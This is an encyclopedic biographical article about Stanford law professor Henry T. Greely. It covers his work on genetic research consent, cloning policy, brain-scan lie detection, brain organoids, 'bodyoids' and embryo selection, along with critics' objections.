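# Henry T. Greely: Stanford law professor and scholar of law and the biosciences

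## From oil and gas law to genetics, 1974 to 2003

Henry T. Greely, usually called Hank, is an American law professor at Stanford University who studies the legal and ethical problems that new biology creates. He directs the law school's Center for Law and the Biosciences and holds a courtesy appointment in genetics. His faculty profile, Stanford Law School's *Henry T. Greely*, lists his main subjects as genetics, assisted reproduction, neuroscience and stem cell research. Both scientists and lawyers read his work, which appears in *Nature* and *Science* as well as law reviews. Its appeal is mostly practical, because Greely tries to work out what a new technique can really do, who will object to it, and what rules might help.

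Greely came to this work late and partly by accident. He told Pashin (2022), in *Exploring Law and the Biosciences*, that a family collection of 1920s Oz books led him to science fiction and then to science, and that he arrived at Stanford undecided between science and policy. He chose policy, and his curriculum vitae, Stanford Law School's *Henry T. Greely* (2025), lists a political science degree in 1974 and a Yale law degree in 1977. He then clerked for John Minor Wisdom, a federal appeals judge in New Orleans, and for Justice Potter Stewart of the Supreme Court. In 1979 he joined the Carter administration, where he worked for about three months in the Defense Department's legal office and then as a staff assistant to the Secretary of Energy. That job ended on January 20, 1981, the day Carter left office.

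Greely then spent four years as a litigator at the Los Angeles firm Tuttle & Taylor, the last as a partner. He was not fond of the work, and his wife, a doctor, hated it. He looked for a teaching post, and in 1985 Stanford hired him to teach oil and gas law. He soon expanded the course to cover energy law and, because he was married to a doctor, began teaching health law as well. His early health work dealt with money, and Stanford Health Policy's *Henry T. Greely* describes an interest in why employers and insurers discriminate among the people they might insure, and whether the law lets them. In 1991 he decided that he could not keep up both subjects and dropped energy law.

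In January 1991 Stanford held a three-day symposium on the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, and the planners wanted a law professor to speak. Greely told Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2026), in *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project*, that he got the job because he was the only one at the law school "who knew how to spell DNA". He spoke about what genetics would mean for health insurance, a subject close to his existing work, and the talk became a chapter in a 1992 book, *The Code of Codes*. He had already worked on bioethics, as principal author of a 1989 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the ethical use of fetal tissue. He still thought of himself as a health policy person until the Clinton health plan failed in 1994.

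### A lawyer who works in bioethics

Greely was entering a field known as ELSI, short for the ethical, legal and social implications of a science. The Human Genome Project funded ELSI research from the start, and for that reason Greely has called the project "the greatest boost to bioethics ever." He told Pashin that he sometimes prefers ELSPI, with the P standing for politics and policy.

He does not call himself a bioethicist, though. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, an interview with Gitschier (2014), he compared bioethics to Latin American studies, which economists, anthropologists and literary scholars can each approach with their own training. On this view, bioethics is a set of questions rather than a discipline like philosophy. He trained in law, and he sees a lawyer as a kind of servant who tells clients what they can and cannot do and leaves the choice to them. The word "ethicist"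 also makes him think of a cop or a priest.

When Gitschier pressed him on how he approaches a problem, Greely described four steps. He begins with the science, asking what has a decent chance of working in the next 10, 20 or 40 years. He drops anything implausible, including the singularity, which he dismissed rudely. Next he asks how the technology would affect society if it worked. He then picks out the consequences that people would find troubling. He admits that this is "cheating a little", because he is predicting what his society will object to and leaving out his own objections. Finally, he looks for interventions that would limit the trouble while preserving the benefits. He once hoped to maximize benefits and minimize harms, but by 2014 he would settle for avoiding a few catastrophes.

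The newborn blood spots he brought up in the same interview fit the four steps, though he did not apply the steps to them himself. The science is already routine. American hospitals take spots of blood from newborns to test for early-onset diseases, and some states keep the spots afterwards. One consequence is that a state that keeps them holds DNA from a large share of its children. Texas had about 5 million spots, and researchers used them. The FBI, for example, used them to estimate how common certain forensic DNA markers are in the population.

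People were troubled that nobody had asked the parents. When Texas parents found out, a lawsuit followed, and the state passed a law requiring informed consent for any research on the spots. The 5 million spots already in storage had to be incinerated. Greely considers this a catastrophe because the families felt wronged and the researchers also lost the collection.

The obvious intervention is to ask for consent, and Greely had some evidence of how people respond. In an Alzheimer's study in Washington State, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted participants' genetic data placed in a shared national database that the consent form had never mentioned. Group Health, a health cooperative and one of the study's partners, objected. Researchers then asked 1,400 of the original participants for permission, and 88% agreed. Among a group of those who agreed, 90% said being asked had been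 important to them. The results are encouraging, but these people had already volunteered for research once, unlike parents of newborns. Greely also concedes that real consent is slow and expensive, and that it skews the data because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

The method's third step is weak because it tests for what a society finds troubling, so a society that tolerates something terrible will find nothing to fix. Greely raised this problem himself, using the Nazis as an example. He has no theory of human rights that would solve it, and says he sets the question aside, as he does with free will. He still considers a few things wrong without being able to prove it, such as infanticide, and he strongly dislikes imposing physical risk on people who never chose it. His harshest words in the interview were for a New Jersey fertility doctor who, around 1999 to 2002, transferred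 mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing parts, which carry their own DNA) into patients' eggs with no animal studies to support the procedure.

### The Human Genome Diversity Project

Greely's first large piece of policy work began in the summer of 1992, when two Stanford scientists, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, invited him to lunch at the Faculty Club to ask about the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan they were working on. Cavalli-Sforza and four colleagues had proposed the project in 1991 to record how DNA varies among the world's peoples. According to Ramachandran and Rosenberg, participants in its first workshop estimated that there were 5,000 populations, counting by language, and suggested sampling 25 people from each of 400 populations.

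A workshop that October discussed sampling populations that were disappearing, and the trouble started when its report called them "isolates of historical interest". The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), an activist group, objected that these peoples were very much alive. In December 1993 Greely flew to Guatemala and drove alone, speaking almost no Spanish, to a meeting of the World Council of Indigenous Peoples. Someone there accused him of working for the CIA, and the council concluded that his project was the "vampire project".

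Debra Harry (1994), in *The Human Genome Diversity Project*, warned indigenous communities that the samples could lead to misuse and exploitation. She objected partly to the premise, which she described as scientists hurrying to collect DNA from peoples they assumed were headed for extinction, so that at least the genes would survive. The *Declaration of Indigenous Peoples of the Western Hemisphere* made a deeper objection, based on the sacredness of all creation and a duty to defend the natural order of life. Patents made the dispute worse. In 1990 California's highest court had ruled that a leukemia patient, John Moore, did not own a cell line that his doctor had made from his tissue, and in 1995 the US government received a patent on a cell line from the Hagahai of New Guinea. Greely says that he told RAFI at length that the project had nothing to do with the Hagahai patent, and that RAFI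 blamed it anyway. An article from Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organization, defended the project as "resolutely non-commercial" and argued that genome research had so far ignored about 85% of humanity.

Greely chaired the ethics subcommittee of the Human Genome Diversity Project's North American Regional Committee from 1993, and he drafted a set of rules for fieldwork in response. The rules appeared in the *Houston Law Review* in 1997, and a University of Minnesota library also posted them online as the committee's *Proposed Model Ethical Protocol for Collecting DNA Samples* (1998). The committee would not support researchers who broke the rules, and the project could refuse their samples.

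The most unusual rule required researchers to get the informed consent of the group, given through whatever authority its own culture recognized. Each donor also had to agree individually, as research ethics already required. The Spanish edition, the same committee's *Propuesta de Protocolo Ético Modelo para la Recolección de Muestras de ADN*, explains that the committee thought individual consent insufficient because the project was meant to study populations, so populations should have a say too. If the Navajo Nation said no, the project would take no samples from any Navajo, including one who wanted to take part.

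Several pages discuss who could speak for a group. To sample a Navajo village, a researcher needed agreement from both the village and the Navajo government. The Cree had no body above their separate bands, so each band decided for itself. Among the Cheyenne, both the official tribal committee and the Council of Chiefs had to approve. No one could consent for all Irish Americans, so the researcher's duty was only to the local community, where a parish priest might be a useful person to talk to.

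Researchers had to study the culture before making contact. The first visit would rarely include sampling, because a team that arrives with its equipment and funding in hand will pressure people to agree. Building enough trust might take a year or more. Researchers also had to explain the possible commercial value of the samples, however small, and treat the community as a partner in planning the work.

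Greely gave Ramachandran and Rosenberg two reasons for group consent. The ethical reason was that the research is about the group and affects it. The political reason was that a project is much easier to defend if its organizers can promise never to sample people who have refused. RAFI still called the project biocolonialism, and some of the project's own scientists complained that a group veto took away an individual's right to choose. That restriction was openly accepted in the protocol. But a better consent procedure could not satisfy people who thought that collecting DNA violated the natural order.

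In 1999 the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* published David Resnik's paper on the Human Genome Diversity Project with 20 responses, including one by Harry and Jon Marks. The title of Greely's three-page reply, *The Overlooked Ethics of the Human Genome Diversity Project* (1999), suggests he felt the debate had ignored ethical work already done.

Nobody ever tested the protocol. The project's international committee did not adopt group consent, and the North American committee, which did, never collected a sample. The NIH gave the project no grants of its own. A collection of 1,064 cell lines survives in Paris. Other researchers assembled it, largely at their own laboratories' expense, and geneticists still use it. The argument over group consent also continued. Starting in 1989, Arizona State University researchers took DNA from the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon region,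 and reused it without the donors' consent to study schizophrenia and migration. The geneticists and ethicists interviewed for Undark's *For Vulnerable Populations, the Thorny Ethics of Genetic Data Collection* (2019) all wanted researchers to engage with communities, but they disagreed over whether a community must consent or whether respectful dialogue is enough. Greely thinks the protocol had some influence but admits that he cannot prove it. He counts it among the things in his career that he is proudest of, and says the project as a whole "set my career."

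### Cloning Californians?

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and California became the first American jurisdiction to ban human reproductive cloning. The law set the ban to expire at the start of 2003 and called for an expert committee to advise on what should replace it. Greely was one of the twelve members who began work in 1999. Their views shifted over time. The San Francisco Chronicle (2001) reported on an August 2001 draft that would only have continued the moratorium for another five to ten years. Greely was the principal author of the final report, *Cloning Californians?* (2002), which made five unanimous recommendations and reached the legislature on January 11, 2002.

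The two most important recommendations were that California should ban cloning to make a child and allow, but regulate, cloning to make embryos for research. The regulations would prohibit work on an embryo past about 14 days, require informed consent from everyone who donated cells, and require approval of each project by an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects. The report also urged the legislature to leave the details to a state agency.

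Greely (2002), in *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*, explained his advisory committee's reasoning to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that February. All the advisory committee's members agreed that reproductive cloning was too dangerous for the resulting child. In other mammals it had produced miscarriages, stillbirths and birth defects at ten times the normal rate. Most members would have banned it even if it were safe, but they could not agree on why.

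On research cloning, he argued that nearly every objection was an objection to destroying embryos, and that the country had already reached an uneasy compromise on that issue, with no federal money but no general prohibition on private work. The only new argument was that cloned research embryos would lead to cloned babies. Greely called it "largely silly" and compared it to banning cars because bank robbers drive them. He said anyone ready to break the law could make an embryo without stealing one from a laboratory, and the hard part would be bringing it to term. This answers the worry about theft well but is weaker against the worry that legal research would improve the technique for everyone, although he did grant that the argument was a reason for closer regulation.

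His case for leaving the details to an agency came from problems he found in the wording of other people's bills. One proposed definition of cloning seemed to cover ordinary human reproduction. A Florida bill banned creating a "second genetic duplicate" of a person, which presumably allowed a first. Even California's law, which he thought was the best of them, could be read to cover some fertility treatments that had nothing to do with cloning. He expected science to keep moving faster than statutes, so he wanted legislators to define the banned act broadly and let a regulator adjust the wording.

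Regulators would still need some way to control private laboratories, and Francis Pizzulli, another lawyer on the panel, doubted that the state had one, California Healthline reported in *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning*. A bill to ban reproductive cloning was already before the state senate, according to Beliefnet's *California bills address human cloning* (2002). By the end of the year, the legislature had also ordered the state to set up a new committee to advise it on human cloning and related biotechnology, in a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 24186* (2002).

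## Building institutions and advising governments on brain and stem cell research

In November 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, with priority for work on human embryonic stem cells, which the federal government would barely fund. The new state agency that distributed the money wrote rules for the scientists it funded, and the state health department had to write guidelines for everyone else. Greely joined the department's advisory committee in June 2005 and has chaired it since February 2006, according to his Stanford Law School curriculum vitae (2025). The guidelines require a committee at each institution to approve embryonic stem cell experiments before they begin, much as the cloning panel had wanted a review board to approve each project. Greely also sat on Stanford's own stem cell oversight committee, which worked under similar rules, from 2005 to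 2013.

Greely has directed the Center for Law and the Biosciences since 2004, and much of its work is teaching. Stanford Law School's *Center for Law and the Biosciences (CLB)* lists an introductory course, courses on biomedical innovation and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and seminars on genetics and neuroscience. The Center also runs a public workshop two quarters a year, where outside experts present new work to the students. It has fellowships for students and postdoctoral researchers. One current fellow, Claire McGovern, has written about what laboratory-made eggs and sperm would mean for having a child with someone who has died. The Center interprets "biosciences" loosely. For example, its October 2026 calendar included a talk on fish passage laws in three western states.

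Greely's other institutions mostly concern neuroethics, the study of ethical, legal and social questions raised by brain research and its uses. He was one of four founders of the International Neuroethics Society in 2006 and its president from 2017 to 2019. From 2007 to 2010 he co-directed the Law and Neuroscience Project, which the MacArthur Foundation funded to study how courts could use brain science. He also directed the Stanford Program in Neuroscience and Society, from 2014 to 2017 according to his April 2025 CV. His Stanford Law School faculty page still lists him as director, but it is probably out of date. The *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which he co-founded and has co-edited since 2013, is published by Oxford University Press and covers the whole field of law and the biosciences.

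### Approving lie detectors before sale

In March 2006 Greely organized a conference at the Center called "Reading Minds". One speaker was Steven Laken, chief executive of Cephos, a company that planned to sell lie detection by brain scan and had advertised accuracy above 90%. A rival, No Lie MRI, apparently expected to charge about $1,800 a test. In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection* (2007), Greely and Judy Illes, a neuroethicist then also at Stanford, called for regulation of the new business. They mention in a footnote that a television crew had filmed Greely for a segment in which No Lie MRI would test a woman who wanted to prove her fidelity to her husband. The program canceled the segment because she changed her mind.

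Greely made the case more briefly in a chapter of *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*, a volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A polygraph measures signs of anxiety, such as blood pressure and sweating. The new companies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are most active. By March 2007, eight laboratories had published at least twelve peer-reviewed studies linking deception to particular patterns of brain activity.

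Greely found six flaws in this research. Hardly anyone had replicated the results, and the studies often disagreed about which brain regions were associated with lying. Only three of the twelve studies tried to tell whether an individual was lying. The rest reported group averages, and Greely pointed out that a group of football kickers and linemen could average 200 pounds even if none of them weighed close to that. The largest study had 31 subjects, and most subjects were young, healthy and right-handed. They had been told to lie, about a playing card or about a ring they had taken from a room, for a bonus of at most $50. Finally, a subject could ruin a scan by moving his tongue, and nobody knew what would happen if he silently recited the multiplication tables while answering.

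The companies could sell their scans anyway because American law barely regulates lie detection. The main exception is a 1988 statute that stops most employers from testing workers and job applicants. Greely himself had taken a polygraph at 21, when he applied to tend bar at a pizza parlor. Courts are stricter, and outside New Mexico they generally exclude polygraph results as unreliable. In 1998, four Supreme Court justices wrote that even a very accurate machine would intrude on the jury's job of deciding whom to believe. Greely wanted the rest of society to be as careful about lie detection as the courts.

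Greely proposed regulating lie detectors like drugs. Nobody could use one outside research until its maker had proved to a regulator that it was safe and effective. He was agnostic about whether fMRI would ever meet that standard. If it did, it would bring real benefits but also hard arguments about privacy. A lie detector that doesn't work, he argued, "has only harms", because honest people fail it and villains pass. He would have banned the polygraph for the same reason, but he thought it was too well established.

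"Only harms" is a slight overstatement, since a guilty suspect who believes in a useless machine may confess. But that benefit depends on fooling the suspect, and it doesn't help an employer or spouse who relies on the result. The bigger difficulty is in the scheme's details: how accurate a machine must be, which agency should judge, and who should pay for the trials. Greely acknowledged all this in the chapter and referred readers to his article with Illes, where their answers drew largely on the FDA.

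Congress never set up such a system. The issue reached judges instead. According to a review by Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014), at least three American courts had been asked to admit lie detection scans. The courts excluded the scans, which protected juries but not people who took the test outside a courtroom.

### Looking for memories in brain scans

A scan might also show whether a suspect recognizes a face or a crime scene, whatever he says about it. A court in India had already admitted such evidence in a murder trial, from a method based on the brain's electrical activity. In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) tested how well fMRI could detect recognition. The Law and Neuroscience Project helped fund the study. Jesse Rissman and Anthony Wagner were memory researchers at Stanford, and Greely helped design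 the study and write the paper.

In the first experiment, 16 people studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later they lay in a scanner and looked at 400 faces, half of them new. For each face they chose one of five answers, ranging from a clear memory of having studied it to high confidence that it was new. They were right about 71% of the time. The researchers then used the brain activity that followed each face to train a classifier, a statistical program that learns to sort examples into two groups.

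The researchers scored the classifier by how likely it was to assign two scans correctly, given one from each group. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.83 at separating old faces that people had recognized from new faces that they had correctly called new. It was right 76% of the time when it classified every face, and up to 95% of the time when it classified only those for which its evidence was strongest. It did about as well when the researchers trained it only on other people's brain scans. That would be useful to the police, because a suspect would not have to help train the program.

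In all those trials, however, people's beliefs about the faces were correct, so the researchers had to test belief and truth separately. For old faces, the classifier scored 0.75 at telling those people recognized from those they had forgotten. For new faces, it scored 0.70 at telling false recognitions from correct rejections. So it could detect belief even when the belief was wrong. It was much worse at detecting the truth when belief stayed the same. Among faces people weakly believed they had seen before, it scored 0.59 at identifying those they had seen. Among faces they weakly believed were new, it scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

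The second experiment, with seven new people, tested whether the scanner could detect a memory that the subject was not trying to retrieve. The subjects first rated faces for attractiveness, without trying to memorize them. In the scanner, they initially judged only whether each face was male or female, and the classifier scored 0.56 at sorting old faces from new, which was not reliably different from chance. When they switched to deciding whether they remembered each face, the score rose to 0.71. The difference between the two scores was statistically significant, despite the small group.

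These results weigh against using the scans in court. A witness who sincerely but wrongly recognizes a suspect would produce much the same scan as a witness who is right, and the scan would make the mistake look scientific. A suspect who concentrates on something else might show nothing.

Later studies found further problems. PsyPost's *Scientists show fMRI memory detectors can be easily fooled* describes a similar test that Wagner and Melina Uncapher ran with 24 people. Their program was 67% accurate when the subjects cooperated, but on the second day the subjects beat it by disguising their memories. A 2020 review, *Evidence of memory from brain data*, describes an experiment in which one group planned and committed a mock theft, another only planned it, and a third just learned some of the details. The classifier could identify who knew about the theft but not how they knew, so an innocent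 person who had read about a crime might look guilty.

### Human brain surrogates

In a blog post, Greely (2018) wrote that he had thought of his neuroethics work as almost entirely about the effects of neuroscience outside the laboratory. Exceptions included a 2007 article with three Stanford colleagues on the "human neuron mouse", a proposed mouse with human neurons in its brain. By 2018, however, neuroscience research itself was taking up more of his time.

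Until 2022, Greely co-chaired the neuroethics working group at the NIH branch of the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program announced in 2013 to develop better tools for studying the brain. In December 2018 the group published eight guiding principles. Under four of them, researchers should put safety first, watch for effects on a person's capacity and sense of agency, protect the privacy of brain data, and consider how others might misuse their tools. The other four are to be cautious in moving devices out of the laboratory, attend to the public's worries, educate the public, and share the benefits fairly.

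Few people would object to any of these principles, and they don't say what to do when two conflict. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, a 2025 comparison of eight guidance documents, found that the most common theme was bringing ethics into research early and keeping it there. The NIH principles were among the few documents that lacked this theme. In practice, the NIH was already doing some of this. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* records that it funded its first set of neuroethics research grants in fiscal year 2017.

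In April 2018, after a May 2017 workshop at Duke University, Greely and 16 colleagues, including Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke, published *The Ethics of Experimenting with Human Brain Tissue* in *Nature*. They discussed what Greely calls human brain surrogates. Neuroskeptic, in *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, quotes him defining these as "simulacrums of living human brains that are not inside living human beings".

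The best known are brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. In 2018 the largest were about 4 millimeters across and had 2 to 3 million cells, while an adult brain has 86 billion neurons. One of the co-authors had recorded activity in an organoid after shining light on retinal cells that had formed in it. Researchers also use living tissue that surgeons remove when they operate for epilepsy or cancer. The pieces are usually the size of a sugar cube, and researchers can keep slices of them working for weeks. In a third method, researchers put human cells into an animal's brain to make a chimera, an animal with cells from two species. Mice with human glial cells, which support and protect neurons, did better than ordinary mice on some learning tasks.

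Greely and his co-authors considered consciousness in an organoid a remote possibility. They wanted rules early, partly because the existing protections for human subjects cover how researchers obtain, store, share and identify tissue outside a living person, but not what they do to it. No one knew how to test such tissue for suffering either, since the electrical signs of consciousness in an adult may not indicate it in an organoid. The co-authors asked whether a brain surrogate such as an organoid might someday need something like a guardian, and whether a mouse with advanced mental abilities should go to a sanctuary after the experiment. They wanted the research to continue and recommended adding experts to review boards.

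Greely developed the problem in *Human Brain Surrogates Research* (2021), which he wrote alone, and added animals with edited genes as a fourth kind of surrogate. Experimenting on living people would be the best way to understand the human brain, but ethics and law rule out most of the powerful experiments, so scientists use surrogates. The more a surrogate works like a human brain, the more useful it is, but the stronger its claim to the protections that made scientists look for a substitute. Giving up the research would also do harm, because brain diseases cause enormous suffering and most treatments developed in animals fail in people. Greely disclosed that Stanford does some of this research and had paid his center partly for ethics advice on organoids.

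The dilemma is real for a perfect model but may be milder for the models scientists actually need. A researcher studying how one circuit fails in epilepsy doesn't need tissue that can feel anything. For a long time, models could be useful without having moral status, and Greely's argument becomes urgent only where research depends on the whole brain's activity, as work on depression or pain might.

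Most of the organoid scientists interviewed for *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* thought that even rudimentary sentience was not coming soon, and possibly never would. One compared organoids to "something you take out of your nose". Greely served on a National Academies committee that took a similar but more cautious view. In its 2021 report, *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras*, the committee judged it extremely unlikely that organoids would become conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future. It found existing oversight mostly adequate, but said that people should revisit the question as organoids grow more complex. A 2026 review, *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, still treats possible consciousness as a core ethical issue.

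### "Spare" human bodies

In March 2025 Greely and two Stanford stem cell researchers published *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) in *MIT Technology Review*. They described "bodyoids", living bodies grown from stem cells without the parts of the nervous system that allow thought, awareness or pain. They suggested that human bodyoids could supply organs for transplant and replace people and animals in drug tests, and that animal bodyoids could provide meat without killing anything that feels. Nobody can make a bodyoid yet, but they thought that progress in stem cells, gene editing and artificial wombs had opened a possible route.

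Greely and his coauthors wrote that whether to make bodyoids "will require considerable thought, discussion, and debate", and their official summary calls the ethical concerns "substantial", though their title is much more enthusiastic. Even a hostile article, Catholic World Report's *The use of human "bodyoids"* (2025), credited them with stopping short of advocating production.

The most developed objection came from the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, who argued in *Zombie Bioethics*, an essay for First Things, that a bodyoid would be "a profoundly disabled human being", deliberately made too helpless to resist exploitation. The Free Press also published a version of the essay as *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025). Greely and his co-authors had themselves raised a related worry, that bodyoids might lower the status of real people who lack consciousness, such as patients in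 a coma or babies born without a cerebral cortex. By Kheriaty's account, they answered that a very detailed mannequin would also look like us without being human. He replied that nobody wants to test drugs on mannequins, and that bodyoids are valuable to medicine because they are human.

Kheriaty is right that the mannequin is a poor comparison. But being biologically human isn't enough to make something a human being. A human kidney kept alive in a laboratory is useful for the same reason, and no one thinks it has rights. The dispute is over whether a whole living body without a brain is different from a kidney. Kheriaty thinks it is, and rejects the standard that counts the loss of all brain function as death. He points out that brain-dead patients on ventilators heal wounds and fight infections, and that some have carried pregnancies for months.

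American law accepts brain death as death, and someone who agrees with the law will find bodyoids easier to accept. But a brain-dead patient was once a person who may have agreed to donate organs, and no one caused the condition in order to use the body. A bodyoid could never have agreed to anything, and its makers would have prevented its brain from forming.

By August 2026 the idea had attracted commercial interest. In *Ethically Sourced Humans*, Peabody (2026) linked the Stanford essay to a startup that wants to manufacture brainless human bodies for organs and drug testing, and complained that the science press had not examined the proposal closely enough.

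## The two books on human reproduction and gene editing

Greely's two main books are about choosing or changing the DNA of children. *The End of Sex and the Future of Human Reproduction* (2016) predicts that most parents will one day select their babies from a large batch of laboratory embryos. *CRISPR People* (2021) is about the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. Much of the second book follows from the first, because parents who can select an embryo without a disease rarely need to edit one that has it.

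### A hundred embryos

Parents can already select embryos through preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which a clinic makes embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), tests a few cells from each, and transfers a chosen embryo to the womb. Clinics have offered PGD since about 1990, but few people use it. The Aquila Report's *In 20 to 40 Years Most Americans Won’t Have Sex to Reproduce*, a partial repost of an essay Greely wrote for Vox in 2016, puts it at about 2,500 of the 4 million American births the year before. Greely blamed the limits of the tests, which could look for only one or two traits at a time, and the demands of IVF, which requires a woman to inject powerful hormones for weeks so that a doctor can harvest her eggs. The most basic version cost about $15,000 in California, and side effects put several hundred American women in the hospital each year.

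The process Greely calls "Easy PGD" would remove both obstacles. A woman gives a clinic a small skin sample. The clinic turns the skin cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University first made these from human cells in 2007. The clinic then turns the stem cells into eggs, a step called in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), and fertilizes them with her partner's sperm. An egg harvest usually yields about a dozen eggs, but the laboratory could make any number, so Greely assumes 100 embryos. The clinic reads each embryo's whole genome, and the parents decide what they want to know and which embryo to transfer.

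Parents could learn five kinds of things from the tests. The results would be most reliable for serious childhood diseases, most of them rare. The tests would also show the child's sex, the risk of some later diseases, and a good deal about looks. Behavior would be much harder to predict. One sample profile in the book describes a girl with dark eyes, an above-average risk of colon cancer, and a 55% chance of scoring in the top half on the SAT.

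In *The Technology That's Changing the Future of Human Reproduction*, an excerpt from his introduction, Greely expects most people with good health coverage to conceive in clinics within 20 to 40 years, or between 2036 and 2056. An anonymous and hostile review, *Book Summary and Review IV* (2024), quotes him as predicting that 60 to 70% of American pregnancies would begin with Easy PGD ten years after it becomes available, and as saying he could imagine 90% in the long run.

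### Why people would use it

Greely acknowledges that feasible technologies can fail, as the supersonic airliner did. He thinks this one is different partly because companies and governments are already funding the research it needs, making sequencing cheaper and learning to control stem cells in order to treat disease. The first customers would be infertile people, and he told GOOD that no politician will want to tell a man who had testicular cancer in his youth that he can't become a genetic father. Gay couples might also have children related to both partners. Everyone else would follow once they trusted the safety record, since 1 to 2% of babies have a serious genetic disease.

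He also expects it to be free, because sick babies are expensive and insurers would save money by preventing their births. Greely predicted that sequencing a genome would cost $50 within 20 years, or $5,000 for each couple's 100 embryos. If IVF still cost $15,000, a rough calculation puts the cost of treating 100 couples at $2 million, which would prevent the births of one or two very sick babies. Few insurers would save money at that price. Egg harvest accounts for most of the cost of IVF, so the total would be much lower without it, but nobody knows what laboratory eggs will cost. An insurer could also test the parents first and pay only for couples at high risk. That would miss new mutations but catch many of the inherited diseases for much less money.

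American law would not stop Easy PGD by default. Greely told Samorodnitsky, in *Henry Greely, bioethicist and attorney, on why genetic tech isn't so scary*, that the FDA would judge its safety and effectiveness, and that any further regulation would require new laws. In late 2017, he also observed that the American right-to-life movement had shown no interest in the embryos that fertility treatment destroys.

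That is no longer true. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and in February 2024 Alabama's highest court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics there suspended IVF until the legislature gave them legal protection. Greely's Stanford Law School CV lists a 2022 article on the end of *Roe* and the future of embryos outside the body, and an essay he wrote with Kira Peikoff in March 2024, "Today's Politics Threatens Tomorrow's Reproductive Technologies". Easy PGD would be even more exposed to such rulings than IVF, because it makes 100 embryos to use one or two.

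### Harms and rules

Greely wants extensive safety testing before anyone uses Easy PGD, but most of the harms he discusses would remain even if it were safe. Stanford Law School's *The End of Sex?* reports his worry about fairness, since rich countries might pay for everyone but poor countries probably could not. He also points out that a thief could take cells from someone's discarded coffee cup and make that person a parent without their knowledge. He proposes requiring documentation of where the cells used to make eggs or sperm came from.

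Greely finds disability the hardest subject. At a conference he organized on PGD, a Stanford graduate with spinal muscular atrophy told him he was saying that she should not have been born. Greely answered that he was only saying her parents would have had a choice about whether she had the disease. "Me without a disease is not me," she replied, and he told GOOD that she was right. Embryo selection brings a different child into the world rather than curing anyone. Greely also fears that as a disease becomes rarer, research and social support for the people who have it will shrink. He still favors allowing selection because suffering always means suffering, even though disability sometimes leads to wonderful things.

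Greely would leave nearly all the choices to parents. He told Samorodnitsky that the only one he might regulate was deliberately choosing an embryo with a very serious disease such as Tay-Sachs. He wasn't sure he would ban even that, because it is too hard to define which diseases are serious enough. He is also wary of a law that would allow parents to screen only for the worst diseases, since the government would then be declaring which lives are worth living.

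Critics doubt that parents' choices would be free. Law & Liberty's *A Modest Proposal to Create a New Humanity* argues that a culture devoted to healthy children would bias those choices against disabled people. It points out that Greely finds it impossible to object to parents who avoid serious disability, but that he doesn't say the same of parents who choose it. Ball (2016), in *Is this the end of sex?*, thinks peer pressure could make Easy PGD popular even if it did little good, and complains that Greely gives this little weight. Leaving decisions to parents protects them from pressure by the state, but not by relatives, schools and advertisers. This is a gap in the book, and its own forecast makes the gap worse, because if 90% of pregnancies began in a clinic, the other 10% of parents would be under pressure to explain why theirs hadn't.

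Greely has a better answer to people who call the technique unnatural. He argues that civilization is mostly unnatural too, so anyone who accepts the convenient parts must say where the line is and justify it. The Catholic Health Association's *Literature Review Future Directions in Assisted Reproductive Technology* quotes this passage. Greely concedes that Catholic teaching, which also rejects IVF, is at least consistent. The anonymous reviewer objects to another part of the argument, in which Greely lists the strange ways that animals reproduce. The reviewer is right that bees and sex-changing fish don't make a laboratory procedure natural, but this objection doesn't answer Greely's demand that critics justify where they draw the line.

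### The forecast after ten years

Ball's main objection is that the choice would be "simultaneously overwhelming and ambiguous", because no one can weigh a lower risk of schizophrenia in one embryo against a lower risk of colon cancer in another when there are 98 more to compare. Greely's reply, in the interview with Samorodnitsky, is that well-advised parents would rule out five or ten embryos on good evidence and pick among the rest on weak evidence or at random, and that this would be no worse than what happens now. He told GOOD that he would ignore a 53% chance of being in the top half at math.

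The reply supports allowing Easy PGD, but it weakens the forecast. If the useful information is mostly about rare diseases, a fertile couple would go to a clinic to avoid a risk of 1 or 2%. A reviewer for Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, doubts that most of them would do so within 40 years. The reviewer notes that proving the children have no long-term health problems would take decades of observation, and that many people resist medical help with something they can happily do on their own.

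The evidence since 2016 supports this caution. When Greely wrote, Mitinori Saitou's team in Japan had already bred mice from laboratory-made eggs and sperm. But of five mice born from sperm made with induced stem cells, two died young of unusual cancers. The work has proved much harder with human cells. According to a recent review, *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, researchers can make early human germ cells and push some of them into the first phase of meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. Some experiments have produced cells that resemble eggs, but nobody has made a working human egg or sperm from stem cells.

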